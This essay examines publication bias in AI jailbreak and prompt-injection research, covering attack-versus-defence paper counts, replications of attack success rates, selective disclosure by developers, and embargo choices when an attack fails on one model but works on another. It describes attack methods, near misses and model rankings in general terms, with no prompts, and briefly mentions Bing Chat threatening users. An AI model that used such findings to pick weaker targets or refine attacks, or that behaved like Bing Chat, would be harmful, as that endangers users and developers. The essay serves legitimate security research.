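A carefully worded report of three failed campaigns can still mislead readers if other teams broke the same assistant and told nobody. Readers can also overestimate how easily an assistant is broken if three teams publish working jailbreaks and thirty others never mention that they failed. Academic researchers and developers decide much of what reaches the public, and their interests are opposed. Researchers earn recognition for attacks that work, so their papers may overrepresent successes. Developers' reports may overrepresent failed attacks because developers benefit when customers and regulators believe that safeguards hold.

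### What researchers publish

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, compared the number of attack and defence papers cited in 16 systematisation papers, which are long reviews that organise the research on one security topic. Zhang classified the cited works mostly by their titles and the reviews' descriptions of them, and excluded those with no clear main contribution. The 16 reviews cite 644 different attack papers and 518 defence papers. Most of the difference comes from papers in security conferences and journals.

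| Where the cited papers appeared | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 to 1 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 to 1 |
| Preprints and other venues | 123 | 131 | 0.94 to 1 |
| All | 644 | 518 | 1.24 to 1 |

All four leading security conferences publish more attack papers than defence papers, ranging from 1.95 attack papers per defence paper at ACM CCS to 3.50 at USENIX Security. The general AI conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI publish slightly more defence papers, while computer-vision conferences publish far more attack papers. Zhang also examined 21 other surveys, and the 15 that allowed a comparison cited an average of 2.15 attack papers for every defence paper.

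Zhang attributes the imbalance partly to unequal standards. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and attackers without making the system much less useful. A later attack can also discredit a defence paper, while an attack paper often keeps its prestige after the developer has fixed the weakness it demonstrated.

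The counts fit this explanation but do not prove that a study's result affects its chance of publication. To show that, Zhang would have to know how many attack and defence projects researchers started. If twice as many people at security conferences work on attacks as on defences, an unbiased process would produce a ratio of two to one.

The choice of reviews also strongly affects the ratio of attack papers to defence papers. One review, on the evaluation of black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on defences with mathematical guarantees, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the 16 reviews cited 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40 to 1. Without the review of black-box attacks the ratio falls to 1.10, and without the review of guaranteed defences it rises to 1.92. Zhang acknowledges that citations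 in reviews show how their authors selected the literature and do not measure the field's total output.

The labels "attack" and "defence" also don't correspond to success and failure. A typical defence paper reports that attacks failed against a new defence. An attack paper may report that a known threat is weaker than people thought, as one of Zhang's 16 reviews did for attacks that reconstruct private training data. The two-week team has neither a new attack that works nor a new defence, and these counts don't show how many teams are in that position.

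### Whether published attacks work as well as reported

Selection can also happen inside a paper, because researchers choose the models, the judge and the number of tries. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that many jailbreak papers exaggerate their results, often by claiming success rates near 100%. One earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, they read the full answers and found them generally vacuous or incoherent.

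StrongREJECT is a set of 313 forbidden requests with a judge that scores each answer from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and any other answer gets the average of its ratings for how specific and how convincing it is. Its creators tried 37 jailbreaks on three models. On GPT-4o, the best single jailbreak averaged 0.74 and only one other scored above 0.5. The scores were usually well below those in the papers that introduced the attacks.

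Souly and colleagues traced much of the difference to earlier judges, most of which counted an answer as a success if the model did not refuse. They also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model less competent, so an attacker may get a willing answer that is useless. They sent the same disguised requests to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so that only the quality of its answers could vary. The disguises that best overcame refusals in other models tended to produce the least useful answers from Dolphin. GPT-4o also did worse on ordinary exam questions when the researchers disguised them in the same way.

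*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a later paper, supports the point about judges. Eight attacks on three small models had an average success rate of 68.3% under keyword matching, but 26.8% under StrongREJECT's written criteria, applied by a different judge model. The researchers adapted the attacks to their own equipment and did not try to reproduce the original papers' rates, so their figures do not show that any particular paper's rate was exaggerated.

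*MT-JailBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for attacks that unfold over a conversation. It compares each attack's self-reported success rate with the rate when three judges must all agree. Rates fell most for attacks whose creators had used lenient yes-or-no judges. Requiring agreement can only lower a rate, so the differences in how far the rates fell are more informative than the fact that they fell.

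A lenient judge helps a paper on an attack because each false alarm reports a failed attempt as a success, as Mu (2026) notes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. Readers often cannot check for this because, as Chouldechova and colleagues observe, jailbreak studies seldom set out systematic criteria for success.

The largest replication among these studies found little sign that published attack success rates are generally exaggerated. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used AI agents to turn published descriptions of 30 attacks into working code. They reran each attack with the dataset and model from its original paper, and the same judge where practical. The reproduced success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average, ranging from 16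 points lower to 20 points higher.

The procedure favoured agreement with the published rates in one respect. When a reproduced attack fell more than 10 points short of its paper's rate, a second agent looked for mistakes and repaired the code, but Fang and colleagues did not apply this step to attacks that did much better than reported. For the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, the repairs reduced the average gap from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without the repairs, the average for all 30 attacks would have been roughly 1.5 points below the published rates, which is still close.

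The two findings are compatible because the studies tested different things. Fang and colleagues largely kept each paper's definition of success, so they checked whether researchers had reported their measurements accurately. Souly and colleagues changed the definition and asked whether the answers would help an attacker. A paper can accurately report a 90% success rate even if its judge counts useless answers as successes. Fang and colleagues also matched only one setting per paper, using a model from that paper's main results table, so their comparison with the published rates cannot show whether researchers had tried the attack on other models and left those results out.

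### What developers publish

Companies have a motive to publicise tests that their models passed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that developers disclose selectively and that this biases the evidence available to governments. Its example is Bing Chat, an assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023. Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft corrected the problems but never published a report on the technical and organisational decisions behind them. The paper attributes the lack of a report to Microsoft's interest in good public relations.

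This is one incident, and Casper and colleagues do not estimate how often developers withhold unfavourable results. It is also an imperfect example of a hidden test, because users had already made the failures public and Microsoft withheld an explanation for them. The concern about negative results is that a company might run ten security tests and publish only the three that went well.

Measuring selective publication would require a list of every test a developer ran, including unpublished ones. An outsider who reads reports of 20 tests in which a model resisted attack cannot tell whether the developer ran 20 tests or 200. Academic research has the same problem, but other researchers can at least rerun a published attack. Outsiders usually cannot rerun a developer's internal tests, because the model version and the attack log are private.

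Developers also have motives that compete with looking safe. Anthropic published serious weaknesses in its own Constitutional Classifiers, although it mentioned some universal jailbreaks only in a footnote. Companies may keep good news private too. Zhang cites a review of model theft whose authors knew of no industry defences against several kinds of attack, and suggests that such defences may exist as trade secrets. If so, the public record understates how well some systems resist attack. Developers' reports plausibly lean towards good news, but neither Zhang nor Casper and colleagues measure by how much.

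Developers and academics also overlap. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. Company researchers publish successful attacks too. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped break the 12 defences in the 2025 study of adaptive attacks. An employer's interests may still influence which tests it pays for and which results it clears for release.

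### Measured bias in other sciences

Researchers in other fields have measured selective publication more directly, for example by following a known set of studies from the start. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a 2014 investigation of social-science experiments by Franco and colleagues. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies with null results, and 60 points more likely to be written up at all. Much of the loss therefore occurred before any editor saw a manuscript. The equivalent in security testing would be a team that files away its log and starts on another model without writing up the results.

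Another way to measure this distortion is to compare ordinary papers with registered reports. Reviewers assess a registered report's question and method, and the journal decides whether to publish it before the researchers collect their data. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

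According to the study, less publication bias, fewer false positives from flexible analysis, or both could plausibly explain the gap. The two groups may also have tested different kinds of hypothesis. If researchers tend to choose registered reports for claims they doubt, such as famous results they want to check, those papers would contain more null findings even without bias. The 52-point gap therefore does not directly measure how many null findings ordinary journals lose.

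The closest comparison comes from machine learning. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve fluid equations. Engineers can already solve these equations numerically, and the main promise of machine learning is to solve them faster. Of 82 papers that compared machine learning with a standard method on speed or computation, 76 claimed that machine learning did better and only four that it did worse.

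Sixty of the 76 favourable papers, or 79%, used a weak baseline, comparing the new method with an unnecessarily slow version of the standard one. Some ran the standard method at a much higher accuracy than the new one and compared running times. Others chose an inefficient standard method. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method performed better in seven. One machine-learning method that its paper had described as up to 1,000 times faster turned out to be seven times faster.

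The 79% figure measures unfair comparisons, not missing papers. To test for selective reporting, McGreivy and Hakim used a natural experiment, comparing the 76 favourable papers with 60 papers on a different machine-learning technique that specialists know to be slower than standard methods. The comparison of speed or computation required appeared in 80% of abstracts in the favourable group but 8% in the other, where only seven of the 60 papers mentioned it anywhere. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of reporting bias but not proof, since other factors might contribute.

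Jailbreak research also has a weak-baseline problem. In one test, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared an attack that rewords requests with one that uses fictional scenarios. The rewording attack led by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 responses per request and the fictional one had a single response. When both could generate at most five, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points. The change also reduced the number of separate searches it could run, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal. But a researcher who published only the first comparison would have reported a clear winner without showing that the result depended on the settings.

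The percentages from psychology and fluid dynamics do not transfer to security testing. Psychologists mainly worry that a published effect does not exist. A published jailbreak is easier to check because another team can often rerun it. Fang and colleagues found that most of the attacks they rebuilt came close to their reported rates. Selective publication in this field is therefore more likely to exaggerate how typical working attacks are than to fill the record with attacks that never worked.

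Missing studies are also harder to define in AI security than in psychology. A psychologist whose experiment finds nothing still has a finished study, but a security researcher whose attack fails usually changes it and tries again. A single paper on a working attack may therefore follow hundreds of failures that nobody regarded as studies. Finally, psychology journals mostly favour results in one direction, while AI developers and attack researchers favour opposite results. Evidence from other sciences makes it credible that selection in AI security is substantial, but it cannot show whether developers or attack researchers influence the overall record more.

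### How large the distortion can be

An invented example shows how much selective publication could change a reader's picture. Suppose that researchers run 100 tests of equal size on one model, each with a different attack. Twenty of the attacks are effective and succeed in 60% of attempts, and the other 80 are weak and succeed in 2%. The true average is

(20 × 60% + 80 × 2%) / 100 = 13.6%

Suppose the researchers publish every test of an effective attack but only a tenth of their tests of weak attacks. The published record then contains 20 effective attacks and 8 weak ones, with an average success rate of 43.4%, more than three times the true figure. If they instead publish every test of a weak attack and only a tenth of their tests of effective ones, the average falls to 3.4%.

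| What the researchers publish | Effective attacks | Weak attacks | Average success rate | Apparent hours of work per effective attack | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 | 80 | 13.6% | 200 | 60% |
| All effective, half of weak | 20 | 40 | 21.3% | 120 | 60% |
| All effective, a tenth of weak | 20 | 8 | 43.4% | 56 | 60% |
| A tenth of effective, all weak | 2 | 80 | 3.4% | 1,640 | 60% |

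Selective publication distorts the estimate of effort even more than the average. Finding an effective attack took 200 hours, but a reader would infer 56 hours from one selective record and 1,640 from the other. A company that used either figure to budget for security would make a serious mistake. The second row also shows how much partial publication helps. If researchers released half of their weak results instead of a tenth, the error in the average would shrink from about 30 percentage points to 8.

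Opposite biases can cancel out. Suppose academics and a developer each run 100 tests with the same mix of attacks. The academics publish as in the third row and the developer as in the fourth. Together they publish 22 effective attacks and 88 weak ones, and the combined average is exactly 13.6%. But if the developer runs only 50 tests, the combined average is 19.7%. Readers do not know how many tests each side ran or how selectively each published, so they cannot tell whether the biases cancelled out.

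### Why the average is not enough

In the invented example, the highest success rate is 60% whichever tests the researchers publish. An attacker can use the best attack in the record, so the 80 weak attacks lower the average but do not protect the model from the other 20.

In Jailbreak Foundry, Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks and ran them on ten models with the same requests and the same judge. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time on average. Six never succeeded, while the most effective succeeded 94% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, looked much stronger. The average was 9.13%, and 15 of the attacks never succeeded, but one succeeded 82% of the time. A developer could have truthfully published only the results for those 15 attacks and left readers unaware of a severe weakness.

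An attacker who can switch methods does even better. On GPT-4o, the best single jailbreak Souly and colleagues tested averaged 0.74, but choosing the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request raised the average to 0.95. The higher figure may overstate the danger somewhat, because choosing the highest of many scores also favours answers the judge mistakenly scored too high. A real attacker would also have to recognise which answer was correct. Even so, most of the 37 jailbreaks scored poorly on their own, and reporting all those poor scores would not have made the combination less effective.

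Negative results are still useful for questions about typical attacks. They correct averages and estimates of effort, as in the invented example, and help researchers test claims that an attack transfers from one model to another. One attack in Jailbreak Foundry succeeded in 94% of cases on GPT-5.1 and in every case on the open model Qwen3-14B, but never on GPT-OSS-120B. Someone who saw only the two successes might assume that it worked on almost any model. Of the 30 attacks, 20 did transfer widely, succeeding at least half the time on six or more of the ten models. Without the failures, a security team could not tell which attacks transfer widely.

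Failed attempts also matter when they repeat the attack that supposedly worked. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result and could not, which is a good reason to doubt it. If other teams had confirmed that result, failures of unrelated attacks would not have counted against it. Further trials of a confirmed attack can still show how reliable it is. Three successes in 1,000 attempts are less alarming than three in ten, although the lower rate may not matter to an attacker who can automate the attempts.

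Withholding one successful attack can therefore do more harm than withholding many failed ones. In the invented example, leaving out 72 weak attacks more than tripled the average but hid no effective ones. Suppose instead a developer published the 80 weak attacks and withheld all 20 effective ones. The average would be 2.0%, not far below the 3.4% in the last row of the table, but the highest published rate would fall from 60% to 2%. A customer worried about a determined attacker would see no sign that the model had a serious weakness.

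## What attackers learn, and whether delay helps

An embargo gives a developer time to fix a flaw and keeps information from attackers. A failed attack leaves no flaw to fix, which was the earlier argument for publishing negative results at once, but a report of failed attacks may still contain information that attackers can use. Whether the two-week team can safely publish immediately depends on how easily attackers could learn the same things themselves and how much defenders would gain from the report.

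### When disclosure helps security

The legal scholar Peter Swire proposed a model for such decisions in 2004 to explain why programmers say there is no security through obscurity while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the model as four cases, based on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The examples in the last column apply the model to failed attacks on AI models and are not Swire's.

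| Swire's name for the case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example from a report of failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | The general design of a filter, which attackers could infer by probing and other developers could copy |
| Military | High | Low | The exact score at which a filter blocks an answer |
| Information sharing | High | High | A new attack that one model resists and another does not |
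| Public domain | Low | Low | Refusals of old jailbreaks that every tester already runs |

Swire's 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, explains when secrecy stops working. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser on a path, but a trespasser who survives will step around it next time and tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore protects best when attackers get only one attempt, learn little from it and cannot share what they learn. A firewall meets none of these conditions, because a hacker can probe it thousands of times with little effort and post the results.

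A chat assistant is much like the firewall. Anyone with an account can send it well-known jailbreaks and see which ones it refuses, so attackers learn little from a report that it refused them. Swire contrasts the firewall with a hidden camera, which intruders can pass many times without noticing. An AI developer might similarly flag suspicious accounts for review without changing the assistant's replies. Attackers could not easily discover this by probing, so they would learn something new from a report that described it.

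In *Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004), the security specialist Dave Aitel objected to Swire's emphasis on first attacks because an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire replied there that this is not always possible when the program runs on someone else's system. Most commercial chat assistants run on systems the attacker doesn't control, and their developers can limit or close accounts, so they are harder to probe than a model that attackers have downloaded.

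Another critic, Barry Fitzgerald, thought Swire's model oversimplified both camps. In a letter reproduced in Swire (2004), *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, he points out that open-source advocates demand disclosure of programs that people receive but accept secrecy for systems that are not distributed. By that standard, people who download an AI model have a strong claim to full test results, while a developer may reasonably keep a filter on its own servers secret.

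Testers also have to estimate how much attackers learn. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2004) considers this harder than Swire allowed. Defenders who guess too low make bad decisions, such as assuming that attackers will need weeks to work something out. The post adds that outsiders can hardly tell how well attackers trade information underground. Swire agreed that how much attackers learn is often hard to estimate. The two-week team has the same difficulty because it cannot know which of its attacks already circulate in private.

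*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares full and limited disclosure of vulnerabilities in conventional software, and finds that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and raised the risk of a first attack. An LSE summary adds that the total number of attacks was about the same because attacks that started sooner also ended sooner, and suggests that defenders deployed countermeasures earlier. The study shows that publishing working vulnerabilities can help both attackers and defenders, but the two-week team can't use it to estimate how much a list of failed attacks would help either.

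### Why AI may differ from software

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn AI researchers not to adopt the habits of software security without examining them. They wrote the paper after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text-generating model, in 2019. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from software security, saying that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat.

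Those arguments work for software partly because a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are on average harder to change than software. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people cannot easily stop treating a familiar voice as proof of identity. Shevlane and Dafoe expect that some countermeasure will often exist, but tentatively conclude that publication in AI will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

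Their examples concern people who use AI to harm others, whereas a jailbreak is an attack on the AI system itself. The developer of a hosted model can often change a filter for every user at once, which makes the case more like software. A developer cannot do this for a model that people have already downloaded.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework separates two reasons why a publication may not help an attacker. The attacker may get the knowledge anyway, which they call counterfactual possession, or may be unable to apply it. Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

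Researchers often add that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and recommend that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. The two-week team would then consider what attackers could learn from hundreds of reports like its own, not just from one.

### Which methods to skip

Most obviously, a list of failed attacks saves an attacker time. Suppose exactly one of 20 methods works on a model. An attacker who tries them in random order will need 10.5 tries on average. If a report rules out 15 of the 19 that fail, the average falls to three. At five hours per method, the attacker saves 37.5 hours. With automated tools that take ten minutes per method, the attacker saves 75 minutes.

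Publication saves other testers the same time, which they can spend on attacks nobody has tried. For known and automated attacks, then, publication helps attackers little, and the case for waiting is weak. But a detailed account of an attack that takes an expert days to develop could help a good deal if the reader is skilled enough to use it but not to develop the attack alone.

A report can also mislead attackers. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) used an automated attacker against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. Four conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round, and in the others the models tended to settle into refusal. Owiredu-Ashley had trained the attacking model on single messages, and it performed poorly in long conversations, so a better attacker might have succeeded. An attacker who overlooked this might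 conclude that long persuasion is not worth trying.

Near misses are more useful to attackers than plain refusals. In *ADVERSA*, three judges scored each reply from 1 (a firm refusal) to 5 (complete, usable help). A reply that scored 3 contained relevant general information but nothing the attacker could act on. Publishing a prompt that got a 3 would show other attackers which approach to refine.

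The security writer Disesdi Susanna Cox goes further and argues that even a blocked prompt gives attackers a starting point, which they can vary until something works. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, replies that anyone capable of a serious attack has long known how to automate this process. He is probably right about the best attackers, but Cox's worry still applies to those with less skill.

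The team should consider reporting near misses privately to the developer before publishing, even though no attack reached its goal. The developer could use the time to strengthen the safeguard that nearly failed. If the developer does not intend to change anything, a delay only postpones the risk, and the team would do better to publish at once without the prompts.

### Which systems are weaker

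Attackers can also use a report that covers several models to find the weaker ones. Someone who wants forbidden information may not care which model provides it, and will move from a resistant model to a weaker one. But someone who wants to steal data through a particular company's agent can't switch, and gains little from knowing that another agent is easier to attack.

Attackers can make rough comparisons themselves by sending the same known jailbreaks to each model. They need more money and skill to reproduce a careful comparison of expert attacks. But buyers need that comparison too, and most of them cannot run the tests. A ranking also puts pressure on the developers at the bottom, as FAR.AI's leaderboard does. Delaying publication helps if the comparison rests on a specific weakness that a developer could fix soon. But a general difference in strength may last for several versions,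 and buyers would make poor choices while they waited.

### Details of the defence

A report may have to describe the defence to explain why an attack failed, and those details can help an attacker. The automated attack on MELON usually succeeded without any knowledge of the defence, but it did better with full details.

Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles to help researchers study disinformation. When its makers used their own detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless they retrained the detector on many of them. Anyone spreading fake news could have filtered their articles the same way with a freely available detector.

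Defenders gain a lot from a general description of the approach, because other developers can copy it and researchers can look for mistakes. They gain much less from an exact threshold or a copy of the working filter. Delaying publication does not change this unless the developer plans to replace the component. It is usually sensible to publish the design promptly and keep the settings private, much as MLCommons does with its judge.

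### One attack, two models

Immediate publication is hardest to defend when the same attack fails on one model and works on another. Suppose the two-week team invents a new attack and tries it on assistants A and B, which belong to different companies. A refuses, but B complies. The negative result for A would need no embargo on its own, but B's compliance reveals a vulnerability, which the team would normally report privately and agree on a date to publish.

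If the team publishes A's result at once and describes the attack, readers can try it on B the same day. Leaving out the description may not protect B. If people know that the team tests both assistants, B's absence from the report suggests a problem. Explaining why A resisted can also expose B, because if the report says that A's output filter caught the attack, attackers know to try assistants without one.

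The team therefore has to treat the two results as one finding. It should give B's developer the attack and the evidence that it worked, and tell them that another model resisted, because A's defence may suggest a remedy. It should also tell A's developer about the attack, since a variation might succeed against A. The team can publish both results once B is fixed or an agreed deadline passes.

The deadline prevents B's developer from blocking good news about A indefinitely. This is especially important if B is a downloadable model that nobody maintains, since no fix will come. In that case the team could warn the organisation that hosts the model, wait for a fixed period and then publish both results with only a general description of the attack.

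A short head start for B's developer can be valuable. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites a finding by Browne and colleagues that the number of exploits grows roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. At that rate, half of the exploits in the first 90 days would occur by day 23. This pattern comes from conventional software, and attackers may be faster with a jailbreak they can paste into a chat window.

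The team does not have to hold back everything it knows about A. Omitting one failure hardly changes the upper bound on A's success rate, so if the other 3,399 attempts used unrelated attacks, the team can report them immediately and add the last one later. The report must say that further results may follow for any system the team tests. Every report should include this notice, because a notice that appeared only when there was a flaw would reveal that one existed.

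A's developer may not want to wait, since it could win customers by announcing that its assistant withstood an attack that broke a rival. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire later distinguished the security motive for disclosure from the competitive one, and here the two conflict. The team should get the developer to agree to the date before sharing the comparison, or send it the attack without naming B.

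Mixed outcomes are common enough to plan for. *ADVERSA* tested the same five attack goals on three models. Three goals led to a jailbreak on at least one model and a failure on at least one other, while the remaining two failed on every model. Owiredu-Ashley tried each goal only once per model, and the attacker wrote new messages for each conversation, so chance may explain some of the differences. Jailbreak Foundry provides firmer evidence because one of its attacks nearly always worked on GPT-5.1 and never worked on GPT-OSS-120B.

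None of this applies when the attack is already well known. Anyone could have tried it on B, so withholding A's result would protect almost nobody.

### What silence reveals

A team that never mentions B can still expose it if readers notice the omission. The following argument uses invented figures and does not measure how attackers behave.

Suppose outsiders know that a test has taken place, and that 30% of such tests find a flaw. Testers publish 90% of negative results within a week but hold every flaw for 90 days. Of 100 tests, 30 have found a flaw and are silent after a week. Another 70 have negative results, of which 63 are public and 7 are still silent. The chance that a silent test has found a flaw is therefore

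30 / (30 + 7) = 81%

One week without a report has raised the chance that the test found a flaw from 30% to 81%. In general, if a share *f* of tests find flaws, and testers withhold those results but promptly publish a share *s* of negative ones, the chance after that period is *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)). If testers published only 10% of negative results within a week, the chance would rise from 30% to just 32%. Making prompt publication normal would correct much of the bias in the record, but it would also make unpublished flaws easier to guess, because a missing report would be stronger evidence of a flaw.

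An attacker who draws the inference still does not know what the flaw is. The inference also adds little if attackers already assume that a determined effort can break any model, as the UK AI Security Institute's experience suggests. It would be most useful to an attacker who is choosing among several targets, or who thinks a recent update may have introduced a weakness.

A team could prevent the inference by keeping its tests secret, but then outsiders could not tell if it buried an unwelcome result. The remedies below allow outsiders to know about the tests.

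| Remedy | Effect on silence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One delay for all results, such as 90 days | The chance of a flaw stays at 30% during the delay | Readers wait about 12 weeks longer for most negative results |
| A publication date fixed in advance | The chance stays at 30% until the date | If a fix is late, the team must publish an open flaw or miss the date |
| Pooled release of results from many tests | No single test stands out before the release | The whole pool may have to wait for the slowest fix |

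A single delay works only if nearly everyone observes it. A team with good news has a reason to publish early, and each team that does so makes the others' silence more suspicious. A voluntary delay is therefore likely to break down, although developers could make it a condition of access. Extensions also make silence after the deadline more suspicious. Suppose 30 of 100 tests find a flaw, one flaw in five needs more than 90 days, and 10% of the tests that find no flaw are published late for ordinary reasons. After the deadline, 6 tests with flaws and 7 without would still be unpublished, so the chance that an unpublished test had found a flaw would be 46%.

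Announcing the publication date before the test begins also lets readers check whether the team kept to it, but it gives the developer less flexibility. If the developer needs more time, the team could publish an incomplete report on the agreed date. It would then have to publish incomplete reports for some tests that found no flaws, so that an incomplete report wouldn't reveal that a flaw had been found.

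Pooling hides individual test results well, but it gets slower as the pool grows because a larger pool is more likely to include a flaw. If each test has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, a pool of ten has a 97% chance of containing at least one. The organisers could release a total immediately, such as "three of ten systems failed", and name the systems later. Researchers could use the total to correct their averages, but a buyer would still not know which system to choose.

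The drawbacks of any of these remedies outweigh the benefits for a single known attack on a single system. They make more sense for a programme that regularly tests new attacks on many models, because outsiders can learn its schedule and notice a missing result.

### How researchers have decided

Two researchers who reported jailbreaks in 2026 made different choices about delay. Owiredu-Ashley published *ADVERSA* without notifying any of the three developers, reasoning that the study had identified no new technical vulnerability and that the general framings that succeeded were already in the literature. The paper names the models but withholds the attack prompts, which other researchers can request.

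The novelty of a technique is a reasonable test of how much attackers learn from its publication, but it doesn't reliably show what the developer knows. Claude Opus 4.6 fully complied in the first round of two conversations, and Anthropic might have known about the general technique without knowing that it still worked on that version. A private message to Anthropic would have taken little effort and would not have required a long embargo.

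Owiredu-Ashley also withheld the descriptions of two of the five goals, the two that the attacker failed to achieve on any model. Owiredu-Ashley cites the paper's disclosure policy as the reason and does not link the decision to the outcome. This is still an example of publishing negative results promptly while withholding test details judged too sensitive to release.

Rivasseau (2026) reported the successful attack described in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in April and May 2026, and withheld the findings to give them time to work on it. OpenAI engaged within days and Google did not reply. Rivasseau received no meaningful feedback through Anthropic's reporting address, but one of the company's researchers agreed to pass on the details. The paper has since become public. When companies respond this unevenly,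 a team that waits to publish its negative results until another model is fixed may never learn whether the fix exists, which is another reason to set a deadline.

### When no fix is coming

In his April 2025 essay *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, Bargury argues against waiting for a fix before disclosing a prompt injection. He says nobody can fix prompt injection, because an attacker who takes control of an agent can do whatever the agent can do for its user. A developer who blocks one prompt will soon face another, and calling the problem "fixed" gives users a false sense of safety.

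Bargury would treat prompt injections like malware. Security teams share new malware quickly, without waiting for Microsoft or Apple to fix the operating system. They usually share it as a hash, a short code computed from the file. Bargury would keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a developer can correct. The comparison has a practical weakness, because a hash identifies only an exact copy and an attacker can easily reword a prompt.

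Cox starts from the same premise but reaches the opposite conclusion, that publishing a successful prompt when no patch exists helps attackers and makes nobody safer. Miessler replies that defenders can still reduce the risk. He suggests that even defences that stop 50% to 90% of attacks would be worthwhile, though he offers these figures as illustrations, not measurements. He also says that research he had his AI system do favoured openness, but with mixed results.

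Miessler's point about partial defences is also the best reply to Bargury, although Miessler does not address him. If a developer can make an attack much less likely to succeed, a short delay to let them do so is worthwhile, even if a perfect fix is impossible. Successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers suggest that such improvements are possible for jailbreaks. The delay should last as long as the developer needs to put a useful measure in place, and it should end if the developer has none planned.

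Bargury's argument is stronger for negative results. When an agent ignores a well-known injection, no fix is pending and attackers can easily run the same test, so an embargo would achieve nothing. His argument also limits what the report may claim, because another prompt could succeed the next day.

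## Current reporting practice and proposed rules

Readers have to take much of a report on trust, because they rarely see the log of attempts and the developer may have replaced the model before anyone can repeat the test. To judge a claim of resistance, they need to know how many attempts the testers made, how much skilled effort the testers put in, what access they had, which version of the model they attacked and what happened when attacks failed. Developers, government institutes and competition organisers publish some of this information voluntarily and choose what to include.

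### What developers publish

Developers report security tests mainly in system cards, the documents they release with a new model. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has separate sections on an external red-teaming benchmark and on adaptive attackers. As VentureBeat reported, the card breaks down prompt-injection results by the setting in which the model worked, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use.

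| Setting | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |

A customer who saw only the first row would view this model very differently from one who saw only the third. The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost always produce at least one success. The rate of 78.6% suggests that attacks succeeded early against some targets and never succeeded against others.

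Anthropic chose to publish these unfavourable figures, which is evidence that developers do not release only good news. Readers still cannot tell which other settings it tested.

The conditions attached to a result easily get lost when others repeat it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on a later model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a success rate of about 2% in similar scenarios. On a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The article gives both results, but its headline suggests that the problem may be solved. Anthropic's Boris Cherny called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" without giving any numbers. Willison (2026) quotes him and adds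 a reference to the relevant page of the system card.

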